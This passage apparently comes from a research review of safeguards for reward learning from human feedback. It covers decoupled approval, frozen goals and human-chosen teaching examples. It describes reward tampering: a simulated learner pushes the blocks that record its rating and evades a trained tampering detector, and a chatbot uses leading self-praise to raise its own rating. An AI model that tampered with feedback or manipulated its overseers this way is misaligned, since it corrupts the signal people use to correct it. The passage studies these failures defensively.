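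Developers can also fix the goal before the system starts optimising for it. In the usual loop, which *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes, each round of training leads to new comparisons and a revised reward model. If developers stop after one pass, nothing the system does later can change its goal. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an older proposal that goes further. The system first learns models of the world and the reward, then works out its behaviour entirely inside those models, where it can't reach the process that produces the real reward.

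If the goal is frozen, nobody can correct it when new behaviour exposes a mistake in it. Counterfactual learning has a similar drawback. Developers can compromise by freezing the goal for one round at a time and letting people decide when to revise it. A system that optimises only its score in the current round then has no incentive to influence the next set of answers, but one that plans across rounds still does. Freezing the goal also doesn't help if the learner chose the original questions to increase its later reward.

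### Decoupled approval

Sometimes people have to keep giving feedback while a system acts, and its actions can affect that feedback. Uesato and colleagues propose asking about a different action from the one the system takes. At each step:

1. The system observes its situation.
2. It samples two actions independently from its current policy, one to carry out and one to ask about.
3. It carries out the first action, which may interfere with the feedback.
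4. The overseer rates the second action, taking its long-term consequences into account.
5. Training makes the second action more or less likely according to the rating that arrives. The first action gets no credit.

Suppose an office robot can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to whatever rating the overseer gives. If the overseer rates the action the robot takes, working gets 1 and pressing gets 5, so the robot learns to press. Now suppose the robot samples the action it asks the overseer to rate separately from the action it takes, and presses the button half the time. The button then adds 2.5 on average to every rating, so working gets 3.5 and pressing gets 2.5. Working averages 1 more than pressing however often the robot presses, so the robot learns to work.

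Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where a learner collects apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks that the learner can push. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed ratings ever differed by more than 10. Policy gradients and Q-learning, both listed in the table, are standard training methods.

| How the learner trained | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
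|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning, rating the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients, rating the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradients, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the learner could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last learner had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate, but most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came before decoupling, when the approval learners were trained to maximise the rating for each step alone. This gave them no reason to seek out blocks to push, although they still pushed the ones they came across. The researchers also tried penalising tampering with a trained detector, but the learner found ways to tamper that the detector missed.

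The guarantee requires any interference to add the same amount to the rating whichever action the overseer is judging. Uesato and colleagues consider this requirement too strong for many real situations. It isn't met by what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings only of questions about themselves. If the office robot's button added 5 only to ratings of button-pressing, and the robot pressed it half the time, pressing would earn 2.5 on average and working would earn 1. Working would earn more only if the robot pressed the button less than a fifth of the time. The researchers suspect they could prove a weaker guarantee when such actions are rare enough.

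Leading questions break the condition in a more basic way, because the question itself influences the overseer's answer. A chatbot response that includes "I have checked this carefully" can raise its own rating when an overseer reads it, even if the chatbot sends the user something else. Decoupled approval can therefore protect against a system that damages the rating equipment or puts its overseer in a generous mood, but not against one that asks leading questions.

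It also makes the overseer's job harder, because they have to judge an action the system may never take and imagine what would have followed. This brings back hypothetical bias. The experiments did not test this, since a trained network gave the ratings instead of a person.

### Letting the human choose some of the examples

The overseer can also take over part of the choice of questions. In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011), people taught a simulated learner about objects made of two pieces, each with a shape, a colour and a size. A "house", for instance, was any object with a pink triangle on top of a square, so three of the six features mattered.

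The teacher first shows one house, which leaves 64 possible rules because each feature may or may not matter. The teacher then shows a second house in which every irrelevant feature is different, which cuts the 64 rules to 8. The learner can't safely ask about a house like this on its own, because if it changed three features at once and heard "no", it wouldn't know which of them mattered. The teacher then presses an "Any questions?" button, and the learner asks about one feature at a time, which takes three more questions. This takes five examples in total, whereas a learner that only asks questions may need between 10 and 64.

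All ten people who received these instructions taught their concept completely, with close to the fewest possible examples. People who had the button but no instructions did not discover the method themselves. Cakmak and Thomaz add that a constant stream of questions often annoyed teachers in an earlier experiment, and that people liked controlling when the questions came.

This arrangement limits steering, because the learner can't keep an important case out of training if the human shows it. But the teacher must already know the rule, while reward modelling needs only someone who can recognise good behaviour. Showing examples can also take more physical effort than answering questions. Merker and colleagues compared their participants, who answered questions, with 12 people from an earlier study who taught by moving a robot's arm. Physical demand averaged 32 out of 100 for those who moved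 the arm and 4 for those who answered questions, although the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

Human teachers may also waste examples on things the learner already knows. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, give the example of a family teaching a robot to lay the table. One person teaches it about the cutlery on Monday, another teaches it about the mug on Thursday, and the first then teaches it about the mug again.

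One safeguard is an "understanding statement", in which the robot shows the teacher two arrangements and says which one it has learned to prefer. The robot estimates what the teacher thinks it has learned, then picks the statement that would correct the most mistakes in that estimate, using only statements consistent with what it has learned. In simulations, a learner that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature of the reward, while one with a perfectly informed teacher needed 0.8. With four teachers taking turns, the learner needed 1.1 rounds per feature without understanding statements and 0.95 with them.

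Mirenzi and Admoni then tested the statements on 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. Participants took turns with a hidden artificial teacher. The robot ended up closer to the intended reward with the statements than without them, but the effect size was only 0.30. If the differences between conditions follow a bell curve, about 62% of participants did better with the statements. A simpler statement that summarised the robot's average estimate did slightly worse on this measure (an effect size of 0.24). The two kinds of statement did not differ significantly on a measure of the participants' own contribution.

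The study can't show that human teachers do better than a learner that asks its own questions, because the paper's analysis leaves out the two conditions in which the learner chose the questions. Participants also saw a picture of the correct arrangement, so they knew the goal exactly. Comparisons of this kind are uncommon in related fields too. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found that only 8 of 36 papers on tools for joint data analysis by people and software had compared the combination with either one alone.

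Understanding statements also give the learner a new way to influence its teacher. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) reports that people can work out what a robot has learned from the questions it asks, so even ordinary questions can affect what a person decides to teach next. A learner that gained from staying ignorant about mugs could make statements only about cutlery, all of them true. Mirenzi and Admoni's robot gains nothing from doing this, because a formula picks its statements to correct the teacher's beliefs about what it has learned.

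The learner can also err by reading too much into a teacher's choices. If it assumes that the teacher shows only the most useful examples, it may conclude that a feature the teacher forgot to mention doesn't matter. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how people correct image-labelling systems, warns that modelling the teacher can stop helping when people teach differently from how the learner assumes.

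### Which safeguard fits which failure

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Realism penalty | Impossible or unrecognisable content | Rare dangers, and realistic cases with no clear answer |
| Choosing questions by information gain | Comparisons too close to judge | Conflicts of values, and anything the answer model leaves out |
| "Tie" and "cannot judge" buttons | Forced guesses | People who guess anyway, and hard cases that go unanswered |
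| Several overseers per question | One person's mistakes | Mistakes that everyone makes |
| Random control questions | A slanted or narrow choice of questions | Rare cases, and behaviour newer than the pool |
| Neutral and reversed wordings | Leading wording | Small pushes, and facts that every version omits |
| Separate question writer | Wording that favours the learner's preferred answer | The learner's choice of content, and faults the two systems share |
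| Scoring the questioner only on information | Steering towards an easier goal | Errors in the answer model, and how much is at stake |
| Fixing the goal first | Steering after training begins | Mistakes that only later behaviour reveals |
| Counterfactual learning | Steering through the choice of question | Corrections that people would not have made under the default policy |
| Decoupled approval | Actions that interfere with feedback | Leading questions and outputs that promote themselves |
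| Examples chosen by the human | Important cases the learner doesn't ask about | Goals that people can't demonstrate, and cases they forget |
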